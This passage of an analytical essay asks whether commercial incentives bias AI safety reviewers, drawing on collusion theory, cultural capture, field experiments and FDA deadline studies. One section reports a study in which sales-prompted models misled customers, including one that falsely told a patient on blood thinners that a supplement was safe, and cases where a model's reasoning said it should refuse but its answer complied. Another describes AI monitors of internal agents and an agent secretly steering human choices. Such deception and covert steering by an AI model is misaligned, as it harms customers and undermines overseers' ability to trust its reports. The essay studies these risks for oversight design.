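5. The reviewer compares the favours with whatever the board gives for an honest report.

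The group will spend at most 10 to protect a gain of 10, so the reviewer can receive favours worth at most *k* × *G* = 3. The board must therefore make honest reporting worth at least 3 more to the reviewer than silence. This extra value could come from money, promotion, professional pride or fear of exposure.

The board could reward reviewers for reporting solid evidence of danger. If one review in five turns up such evidence, a reward of 3 costs the company an average of 0.6 per review, which is cheap compared with a serious accident. But the evidence must be hard to fake. Where reviewers have to judge what counts as a dangerous answer, a reward for bad findings may lead to false alarms, just as the fees in Broward County appear to have produced findings of incapacity.

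The board could also separate careers, so that product managers have no say in the reviewer's promotion and cannot offer the reviewer a job. This would make favours worth less and lower *k*. Finally, the board could reduce the stake, for example by not tying the group's bonuses to a launch date, which would lower *G*. The required reward is the product of *k* and *G*, so the measures reinforce each other.

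| Arrangement | Group's gain, *G* | Value of a favour, *k* | Least that honest reporting must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Separate careers | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Smaller stake | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Both | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In practice, *k* will probably change when *G* does. *A Theory of Supervision with Endogenous Transaction Costs*, a later paper in the same tradition, models the cost of a corrupt bargain as depending on the size of the stake, the accuracy of the supervisor's information and how much the supervisor dislikes risk.

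The example also assumes that the group pays for its favours itself. At Birch, the hypothetical company whose reviewers changed a counting rule to meet a launch date, the head of product decided the reviewers' bonuses and so could reward them with the company's money. The limit of 10 then no longer applies, because the favour costs the group nothing. Taking decisions about reviewers' pay away from product managers would probably do more good than any plausible reward for honesty.

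A reviewer and a product group can also agree beforehand that the reviewer will not investigate thoroughly. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and distinguishes it from the usual kind of collusion, in which the supervisor misreports a finding. Agreeing beforehand is safer for both sides because it leaves no hidden test result for anyone to discover.

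A deal to skip the search is also more expensive to prevent. Suppose that a proper search costs the reviewer 0.4 in effort, and that the board cannot tell a reviewer who found nothing from one who never looked. With a one in five chance of a bad finding, the group would spend up to 2 to avoid the search, and that spending would be worth 0.6 to the reviewer. A reward *R* for a bad finding is worth 0.2 × *R* on average, minus the 0.4 of effort. To match the 0.6, *R* must be at least 5, not 3. If only one review in 50 would reveal a danger, *R* must be at least 23.

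Bac and Kucuksenel conclude that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision takes little effort and is likely to produce information. Routine automated tests may meet that condition. Developers most need a reviewer's honest effort in long searches for rare and unfamiliar dangers, which do not meet it.

### Capture without a favour

In these theoretical models, reviewers do not change their minds about whether an AI system is dangerous. They either know that it is and hide it, or suspect that it is and avoid finding out. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), by the American legal scholar James Kwak, describes how regulators can instead come to share an industry's view sincerely. Kwak wanted to explain why financial regulators before the 2007–2008 crisis so often adopted policies that banks favoured. He thought self-interest and honest argument did not fully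 explain this, and proposed that regulators also lean towards the views of people who belong to their own group, have high status or move in the same social circles.

Kwak supports the part about group identity with laboratory experiments in which people gave more money to members of their own group, even when the researchers had assigned the groups at random. Similarly, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff of the new US consumer financial protection agency. A bank executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man answered, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked for the bank's regulator.

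A safety reviewer at an AI developer belongs to the same group as the people they review. The reviewer works for the same employer as the product team, eats in the same canteen and may have joined because they admired the company's models. When the team blames a failure on a quirk of the test, the reviewer is hearing this from colleagues they have every reason to trust.

Status can also sway reviewers. In one experiment that Kwak cites, researchers gave a trivia quiz and named some participants "stars", supposedly for their scores but in fact more or less at random. In a later bargaining game, other players offered the stars more money. People also tend to copy those they admire, even on matters outside the admired person's expertise. Reviewers may therefore give too much weight to a celebrated researcher's view on whether a model that researcher built is safe to release. This is hard to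 distinguish from proper deference, because the researcher may well understand the model better than anyone else.

Personal relationships make it harder for reviewers to disagree with the people they review. A reviewer who delays a launch may spoil months of a friend's work and will have to face that friend the next day, so the reviewer can feel pressure to approve the launch even if the friend never asks for it.

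None of these influences always favours the product. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who often join because they want to protect the environment and expect their colleagues to want the same. Safety reviewers who see themselves mainly as safety professionals might resist their employer for similar reasons, but they might also be too suspicious of a harmless product.

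The theory of cultural capture is much harder to test than Tirole's, since people always have several reasons for what they believe. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak conceded that he could not isolate the effect of culture on regulators' decisions. Researchers have not agreed on a single account of cultural capture either. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 works, found seven descriptions and ten mechanisms, which it condensed into closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. The laboratory results make the influence plausible, but they come from small games, whereas regulators and reviewers take longer to decide and give written reasons.

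### How a company can act against its employees' wishes

Even if no individual reviewer is biased, a company can select its staff and divide information among them in ways that favour launches. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an online essay, starts by observing that for a company interested only in money, destroying the world is no worse than going bankrupt. Such a company would prefer a 10 per cent risk of human extinction to a certain loss of a fifth of its market share. Its employees would presumably object, so the essay considers how the company might take the risk anyway.

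One route is selective hiring. Suppose the true risk of a project is 10 per cent and qualified people's estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 20 per cent, so that they are right on average. If only those who put the risk below 5 per cent are willing to join, the average estimate inside the company will be 2.5 per cent. Even if everyone there reports their opinion honestly, the company will underestimate the risk by a factor of four. The company need not intend this, because worried people may apply elsewhere.

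Information can also fail to reach the people who would act on it. If recognising a danger requires three facts and a different team knows each one, nobody has a reason to object. Kwak mentions a related danger in finance, that a regulator depends on the industry for information it cannot examine sceptically. A product team that chooses which test results to put in a summary has similar power over a reviewer, even if every result it includes is correct.

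The last obstacle is coordination. An employee who does see the danger may expect that if they refuse to work on the launch, they will lose their job and the company will find a replacement and go ahead. If everyone refused together, the company would have to stop, but no one wants to refuse first.

The essay offers this list of mechanisms as proof that such a company could exist, not as an accurate picture of what mainly drives developers' behaviour, though its author believes they play some role in real AI companies. An OpenAI employee replied in the comments that selective hiring was "very real", since many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company or leave under stress. The employee thought deliberate compartmentalisation probably mattered little, because teams in any large company fail to talk to each other by default. Another commenter suggested that many employees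 accept a risky launch because they believe a less careful competitor would otherwise gain power. If so, the company is not acting against those employees' wishes. But employees at several competing developers can believe this at once, and they cannot all be working for the most careful one.

### Pressure on the board

Tirole's remedies depend on a board that wants to hear bad news and is able to act on it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave a reason to doubt this in their theory of "amoral drift", the tendency of listed companies to shed social commitments over time. Imagine a company worth 100 that avoids polluting. A bidder who plans to pollute offers its shareholders 110. A shareholder with a millionth of the shares may dislike pollution but will sell anyway, knowing that one refusal will not change the outcome. Directors who want to keep their positions then have to pollute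 before a bidder does. Many directors also believe the law obliges them to maximise share value.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, applies the theory to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had tried to shield their boards from shareholders, OpenAI by placing a nonprofit in control and Anthropic through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The chapter argues that they should instead have guarded against employees and technology suppliers, to whom they had given large stakes in future profits. It calls these groups "superstakeholders". An ordinary shareholder can sell or complain, but superstakeholders can cripple a company by withdrawing their labour or computing power.

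Shares also change what employees want. Employees on a fixed salary have reason to prefer a stable company, because they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails and will not be paid more if it succeeds. Employees with shares gain when the gamble succeeds. In February 2024 OpenAI arranged for staff to sell shares to an investment firm at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Skilled AI developers could also find new work easily, so they had less to fear from failure than most employees.

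The investors had their own reasons to favour growth. Venture capital firms spread their money over many young companies, hoping for one or two enormous successes, so they have an incentive to encourage risk. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be practically paralysed if Microsoft cut it off. Google and Amazon had put large sums into Anthropic.

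The chapter's main example is the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Within days the board reinstated Altman, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not use it without risking losing the company.

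This fits the theory, though it does not establish why employees acted as they did. They may have wanted to protect their shares, but they may also have trusted Altman or thought the board had treated him unfairly. According to the chapter, one "can only speculate" about the episode. The chapter had no comparable crisis to examine at Anthropic, but it identifies a possible weakness in the company's trust. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company and certain long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees, but according to the chapter, shareholders would probably not do so over an unsafe but profitable strategy. The chapter describes both companies as they stood in early 2025, before OpenAI's restructuring.

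Amoral drift concerns a company's whole purpose, but it can affect an individual reviewer in two ways. First, the reviewer may own shares. If an on-time launch would add 2 to the value of the reviewer's shares in the earlier example, honest reporting must be worth 5 instead of 3, and separating careers does not remove the additional 2. Second, the board may stop rewarding honest reporting, because directors who depend on staff and suppliers who own shares will hesitate to defend a reviewer who delays a major product.

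### What would prove capture

Because capture can take so many forms, people use the word loosely. Wallach calls it "a rather undisciplined political idea" in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). In that book, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard. Their definition, which Kwak quotes in slightly shortened form, is that capture is a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action.

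An accuser must therefore define the interest that the regulator should protect, show a shift away from it, and show that the party that gained deliberately caused the shift. The American research council SSRC notes in an overview that the public interest, and even the industry's, is difficult to measure.

Kwak gives an example in which each part is open to dispute. In 1992 a Californian customer sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest, which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had based its card business, applied to them. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. The sequence looks suspicious, but freeing banks from 50 sets of state rules arguably makes credit cheaper for everyone, and the regulator may simply have thought its reading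 of the statute was correct.

Kwak considers regulators who failed to enforce their own rules harder to defend. One agency let IndyMac backdate an injection of capital so that the bank would look sounder than it was. The agency's own rules supplied the benchmark, so an observer could see the departure from it without a theory of the public interest.

A developer's safety framework can also serve as a benchmark. If a company launches a model without a test that its framework requires, outsiders can clearly identify the departure. Words such as "sufficiently minimize" make the benchmark much weaker, because two honest reviewers can disagree about what is sufficient. The company can also rewrite the framework, and an outsider then has to show that the old version protected the public better.

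Most public evidence about AI developers covers only part of the standard.

| Public evidence | What it can help to establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A developer loosens its safety framework | A shift from the earlier benchmark | Whether the old rule was better, and who wanted the change |
| A former employee says managers rushed a review | Action by the managers | Whether more time would have changed the decision |
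| A company sets the launch date before the review starts | A motive for the product group | Whether anyone pressed the reviewers |
| An approved model causes harm | A bad outcome | Whether the approval was reasonable on the evidence at the time |

Several such items about the same launch are stronger evidence together than separately, but they probably still won't establish intent. Evidence of intent appears in private messages, meeting notes and conversations about pay, which companies rarely release unless a court or investigator compels them to.

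A complete case at Birch would need the original counting rule from January, the test log with 8 successful attacks and the revised log with 5. It would also need the message in which the head of product questioned the incomplete answers, and evidence that the launch date was the reason for the revision. Even this would prove improper influence on only one decision, and Carpenter and Moss require a consistent or repeated pattern. An outsider who saw only the published result would learn that Birch had met its limit.

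Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, which protects companies from accusations based on coincidence but also excludes much of what Kwak describes. A product team may win over a reviewer through friendship and admiration without intending to. Kwak accepts that cultural capture does not always meet the strict definition. A developer's reviews can therefore favour launches even when there is no capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

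Kwak also distinguishes strong capture, which makes regulation harmful to the public, from weak capture, which reduces its benefits without eliminating them. A weakly captured review might still stop the most dangerous models but approve too many doubtful ones. To prove strong capture, a critic would have to show that the public would be safer with no review, perhaps because the sign-off reassured directors or customers who would otherwise ask their own questions.

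## Experiments on reviewers given commercial incentives

Proving that a company captured its reviewers takes evidence of intent, which outsiders seldom get. Researchers can avoid this problem with experiments in which they change how some reviewers are paid, leave the others' pay alone, and check both groups' decisions against what later turns out to be true. Economists have done this with pollution auditors and bank loan officers, who, like safety reviewers, judge whether something risky is acceptable when somebody stands to profit from approval.

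### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses an audit firm and pays it. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report the readings to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the system produced unreliable information.

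Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. Their sample was 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw placed 233 of them under a new system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
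- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper set of measurements would usually cost. Some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
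- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of factories under the old system, where auditors did not expect re-checks. For particulate matter, a harmful component of smoke, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. The auditors reported 7 per cent of factories over the limit, and the engineers reported 59 per cent. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, where it passes without looking suspiciously clean. The hypothetical reviewers at Birch also ended up exactly at their limit.

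The new system removed most of the gap between the reports and the re-checks. The table pools all pollutants and gives the share of readings within the legal limits, calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| System | Auditors' reports | Re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Random assignment, central pay and re-checks | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

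False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 per cent but did not disappear. For particulate matter, 39 per cent of readings under the new system still lay just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of re-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution under the new one. This is evidence against the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. It is probably the most useful result for safety review, because it suggests that the system mattered more than the character of the people working in it.

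Factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Part of this difference comes from several extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1 per cent of readings. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. As Duflo and colleagues point out, the regulator kept its severest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for very large violations, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

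The experiment cannot show which of the four parts caused the improvement, because every factory in the new system received all of them. Pay for accuracy may have helped, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when that pay began. Re-checks may have helped too, since auditors who had recently experienced one also became more accurate at factories under the old system. Neither comparison was randomized, however. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

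The result fits Tirole's account of a supervisor who sides with the agent, because a factory that cannot choose, pay or dismiss its auditor has less to offer them in exchange for a favourable report. Audits priced below the cost of the measurements they required also look like the agreements not to search that Bac and Kucuksenel describe.

### Loan officers paid by volume

*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examines what happened when a large American bank introduced a commercial incentive, rather than weakening one as the Gujarat trial did. The data cover more than 30,000 small-business loan applications in New England in 2004 and 2005, handled by more than 130 loan officers.

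Until 2005 the officers earned a fixed salary for judging applications. Competitors were paying for volume, and the bank wanted its officers to find customers. From January 2005 the bank cut the salaries of about half of them to 80 per cent of the old level and added a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how fast the officer reached a decision. An officer could not take part in the bonus scheme if a later review found more than 5 per cent of their approvals unsatisfactory.

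The officers on the bonus lent more to the applicants they already had. They did not bring in significantly more or better applications, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that they attracted new ones. Compared with officers on a fixed salary, they made 31 per cent more loans, and the average loan was 15 per cent larger. The bank lent more than the customer had requested in about 17 per cent of their loans, against about 3.5 per cent under fixed pay. Decisions came about three days sooner, in a process that normally took around 40 days. The share of loans at least 90 days overdue within a year rose by about a quarter, from 4.2 to 5.2 per cent.

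These averages may understate the risk of the extra loans. Under fixed pay, about 4.2 of every 100 loans defaulted. With the bonus, the same officers would have made 131 loans, and about 6.8 would have defaulted. If the original 100 performed as before, the other 31 accounted for 2.6 defaults, a rate of roughly 8 per cent. The true rate was probably lower, because some of the additional defaults came from lending too much to borrowers the bank would have accepted anyway. Still, the pattern resembles the earlier approval-threshold example, where the additional approvals were the riskiest.

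The change did not show in the loan files. Approved borrowers had the same average credit scores, paid the same interest rates, and received the same risk ratings from the officers. Agarwal and Ben-David explain this by distinguishing hard information, such as a credit score, from soft information, such as the impression an officer forms while interviewing a business owner. Officers on the bonus gave nearly twice as much weight to outside credit scores and two-thirds less to their own risk ratings, which partly reflect soft information. The researchers could not distinguish the remaining weight on those ratings from zero. This suggests that the officers approved applications that looked good on paper and ignored their own doubts. Nobody recorded the doubts, but the inference explains why loans with identical paperwork failed more often.

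Something similar could happen to a safety file. A model might pass every automated test even though an experienced tester has noticed odd behaviour that fits no test category. If the reviewer stops acting on such worries, the file will look as good as before, so a quality check based on it would probably miss the problem.

The bank had two other safeguards, and only one of them worked. Loan officers approved loans in a small committee with the branch manager, whose career depended on how well credit decisions turned out and whose pay was not tied to the new bonus. Lending standards still fell, perhaps because the managers relied on the officers' accounts of the applicants, though the study doesn't test this. The second safeguard was the bank's risk-management division, which checked the pilot's results every month. At the beginning of 2006 it warned that defaults were higher than expected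 and recommended ending the bonus. Management then returned everyone to a fixed salary.

This experiment was weaker than the one in Gujarat because it did not assign officers at random. The bank had kept two personnel computer systems after a merger and introduced the bonus only for officers on one of them. The two groups had similar applications and made similar loans in 2004, and the researchers compared each officer with their own earlier record, so a hidden difference is unlikely to explain such large effects. The officers knew they were part of a pilot, but the increases in approvals and loan size did not fade during its 12 months. An early version of the paper, *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), put the rise in defaults at 28 per cent and found that bad loans were more common at the end of the month. A month-end rush would be the closest thing in these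 studies to a launch date. The version that Agarwal and Ben-David published in 2018 gives 24 per cent, and its abstract omits the month-end result.

An experiment in India had a similar result. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) tested several pay schemes on loan officers from a commercial bank. According to Agarwal and Ben-David's summary, officers whose pay rewarded volume were more likely to approve applications, and loan quality declined. The American result is less likely to be specific to one company, since a working bank in New England and an experimental setting in India produced similar findings.

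Together, these experiments support Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about jobs with several parts. The bank rewarded the parts of the job it could measure, and its officers neglected judgement, which it could not measure. In Gujarat, re-checks made accuracy measurable, and a bonus for accuracy then seems to have helped. Bonuses are dangerous when they reward approval or speed and nobody measures whether the decision was right.

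### AI models with commercial instructions

Developers now give some of their review work to AI models, so it matters whether commercial goals also influence models' judgments. Models earn no salary, but a company can put a sales target in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, gave eight models the role of a sales assistant in 32 situations, such as selling supplements to a person with diabetes or investments to a cautious saver. In each, the products with the highest profit margins carried the greatest risk for the customer. The researchers ran every situation with five system prompts, ranging from a neutral one to one that made revenue "the only metric" and prohibited any caveat that might make a buyer hesitate. A second model played the customer, and a third scored each conversation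 from 1, for protecting the customer, to 10, for full compliance with the harmful instructions. The researchers called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure.

A table of results for the harshest prompt shows that six of the eight models failed catastrophically in 17 to 41 per cent of cases, GPT-5.2 in 2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. In one conversation, Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor. In five others, a model's reasoning before its answer ended with the conclusion that it should refuse, but the answer complied.

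In five of the eight models, harmful compliance tended to increase with the severity of the possible harm, a tendency that would make a safety reviewer badly suited to the job. The other three models showed no clear relationship.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations, including its own. The researchers found almost no favouritism, and human raters largely agreed with its scores (a correlation of 0.84). But the paper reports more than 350 catastrophic transcripts in one place and 500 in another. Commercial pressure also did not cause every failure. In one published transcript, Mistral Large had a neutral prompt that told it to put safety first, but it still helped a customer plan a trip to Syria and deceive their parents about it.

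A larger difficulty is that the models in this experiment were acting as sellers rather than reviewers. No sensible developer would tell an AI reviewer that revenue is the only metric, but one might mention the launch date in passing or tell the reviewer to avoid unnecessary delays. The experiment doesn't show how a reviewer model would respond to that. It does show that models behave very differently under the same instructions, so a developer can't assume that its reviewer will resist commercial pressure just because another model did.

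AI reviewers do have one advantage for researchers, which is that they can judge the same case afresh each time. A human committee can't forget a case, so the earlier comparison between Alder and Birch depended on imagining the same decision with the launch moved to September. A developer could give an AI reviewer the same safety file a thousand times, changing only the launch date, and count the approvals for each date.

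### How much review AI models already do

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected the public figures on this delegation in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They work at Apollo Research, which has tested monitoring systems for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the figures concern AI agents that do research and programming inside the companies while other AI models watch them for harmful behaviour.

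At Anthropic, these monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Anthropic also reports that the monitors flag one or two in every thousand records, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million records a week on its most-used internal platform. People therefore read at most about one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that its monitors send between 1 and 10 in every 100,000 internal coding sessions to human reviewers.

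Low percentages are not alarming in themselves, because if the monitors are good, people should spend their time on the few cases that matter. But there is little evidence on whether the whole system works. Apollo Research has planted faults in records of agent activity to see how many the monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

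Monitoring an agent's work is also different from approving a launch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* states in its summary that developers are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI agents, but the body of the report makes the weaker claim that people still control the important go or no-go decisions and that companies may soon begin to delegate them. The summary's evidence is Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent six months earlier. That estimate covers research work in general, so it is little evidence of who signs off a model.

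Delegation can still affect the sign-off indirectly. AI models already produce some of the data and environments that developers use to test new models, and they summarise, filter and analyse the results. A committee may therefore base its final decision on evidence that an AI model has selected. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. They do not say how often people would have chosen it without the agent, so the size of the agent's influence is unclear. If it is large, an agent biased towards launching could sway a human sign-off without having any authority. None of the experiments described here tested how people decide when they are advised by an AI reviewer that has been given a commercial instruction.

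### From loans and emissions to rare harms

The experiments on people are fairly good evidence that commercial incentives make reviewers more lenient. Trained professionals approved more, or reported less, when their income depended on it, and qualifications, written rules and a quality condition did not prevent this. There is no obvious reason why AI safety reviewers would be immune, but the size of the effect on them is less certain. The loan officers earned an explicit bonus for volume, and the auditors depended on fees from the factories they inspected. A salaried safety reviewer may instead feel commercial pressure through promotions, shares or an approaching launch date, none of which these studies varied. These pressures could have less influence than a cash bonus, or more, because an audit firm that loses one factory can look for another, while a reviewer has only one employer.

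It is also much harder to find out afterwards whether a safety reviewer was right. The bank knew within a year which loans had gone bad, and the engineers in Gujarat could repeat a measurement within days. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose researchers want to compare two groups of decisions with true rates of harm *a* and *b*. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the number of decisions they need in each group is about

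7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*b* − *a*)².

Detecting the difference between the bank's default rates of 4.2 and 5.2 per cent would take about 7,000 loans per group, which a large bank can supply. If 1 per cent of AI launches caused serious harm and a commercial incentive raised this by the same proportion, to 1.24 per cent, researchers would need about 30,000 launches per group. Even if the incentive tripled the rate to 3 per cent, they would need about 760. No developer releases that many major models, so accident records alone could not confirm or rule out an effect like the one at the bank.

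Some parts of a safety review are easier to check than others. A second team could repeat the 1,000 attempts in Birch's test and compare the count, much as the engineers repeated the auditors' readings. That would expose a reviewer who left out failures or never ran the test. It would be less useful for checking the final judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, because there is no later reading to compare it with. In the bank study, the recorded facts about approved loans stayed the same and only the judgement got worse, which suggests that the final judgement is the part of a review that commercial pressure harms.

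An honest report also has to reach someone who will act on it. The auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the trial, yet only the worst polluters reduced their pollution. A safety review body usually reports to the executives who want to launch, so more accurate reviews might change very little unless a board, regulator or court is prepared to act on them.

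None of these experiments tested a developer's own safety committee, and a conventional trial would be difficult because such a committee makes few major decisions and its members know one another. A company that has its reviewers decide old files again to check for drift could run a smaller test by changing the launch dates in some of those files, or by adding a file with a known flaw to see whether the reviewers catch it. This test would probably underestimate the pressure of a real launch, since no colleagues would be waiting for an answer and no money would be at stake.

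## Records and accident inquiries from other industries

Reviewers at drug regulators and patent offices have worked under time limits for decades, and researchers can track what happened to the drugs and patents they approved. The time limits were not assigned at random, so researchers need other ways to separate the effect of time pressure from differences between cases. Inquiries into disasters at NASA and Boeing cover far fewer decisions, but the investigators could read internal documents and question the people who made those decisions.

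### Drug approvals just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then allowed the agency to charge drug companies fees in return for deciding nine out of ten applications on time. The FDA had six months for a priority drug, one that fills a gap or clearly improves on existing treatments, and 12 months for any other. Congress cut the 12-month limit to 10 in 1997. If the agency missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

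Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline more often ran into safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA replied that the study contained errors, and Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but said that the agency's own records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives his corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 per cent later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Fifteen per cent of 88 is only about 13 drugs, so moving a few of them to the other group could change the result noticeably.

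A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first checked whether the deadlines had changed the timing of approvals. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, the approval rate in the sixth month had been unusually low. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when Congress moved the deadline. These patterns are strong evidence that the deadlines caused the rush.

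The evidence on safety is less precise. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high, but withdrawals are rare, and the standard error gives a plausible range of about 1.5 to 32.

Difficult drugs may take longer to review, which would make late approvals look more dangerous even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing treatments, the company's experience and the year. They also matched late approvals with similar drugs approved at other times. Finally, they compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs that had spent about as long in review before deadlines existed, and the result held.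 This comparison is especially useful because a difficult drug would have taken a long time in either period. They acknowledge that other differences could remain. They also had no consistent data on rejected drugs, so the study cannot show whether deadlines also led to hasty refusals.

A rushed reviewer can get a drug's label wrong even when the drug deserves approval. The label sets out doses and warnings, and reviewers usually settle it at the end of the process. In 2003 FDA staff told government inspectors that deadlines made them rush this step and left too little time to consult outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA sent fewer drugs to advisory committees after the deadlines began. It may have consulted them even less in the last two months before a deadline, but only one of the study's two models gave a significant result. An AI developer's reviewers also decide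 late in the process which filters, usage limits and warnings a model needs, and a rushed launch could weaken these even if the decision to release was sound.

FDA researchers continued to dispute the finding. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study had left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear data errors. In their corrected data, the link between time constraints and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) concluded from the FDA's internal records that reviewers might not be able to foresee most serious problems from the information available to them. Drugs with priority status or an initial boxed warning did have more problems later. According to RAPS,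 an association of regulatory professionals, FDA officials explained that doctors accept more risk from priority drugs because these drugs treat more serious conditions.

The critics worked for the agency under criticism, but they also knew its records best. A different team's study of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, published in the medical journal JAMA, supported Carpenter. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that drugs approved near a deadline again had significantly more safety events over a median of 11.7 years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and the rest were boxed warnings and FDA safety communications. Approvals near a deadline probably carry some additional risk, but the very large odds ratio for withdrawals deserves little weight.

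### Deadlines that nobody set

Congress set the FDA's deadlines and attached money to them, but a target can affect reviewers without a law or money behind it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 18.6 per cent of drug approvals in the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Cohen and colleagues knew of no regulator with a year-end quota, and the FDA's budget does not explain the pattern because its financial year ends in September. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. Cohen and colleagues infer that reviewers like to finish pending work before a break.

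Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. The result is statistically strong in Europe, but in the United States it is only marginally significant once the comparison is limited to drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. In years when an unusually large share of approvals came in December, the December drugs had even more reports.

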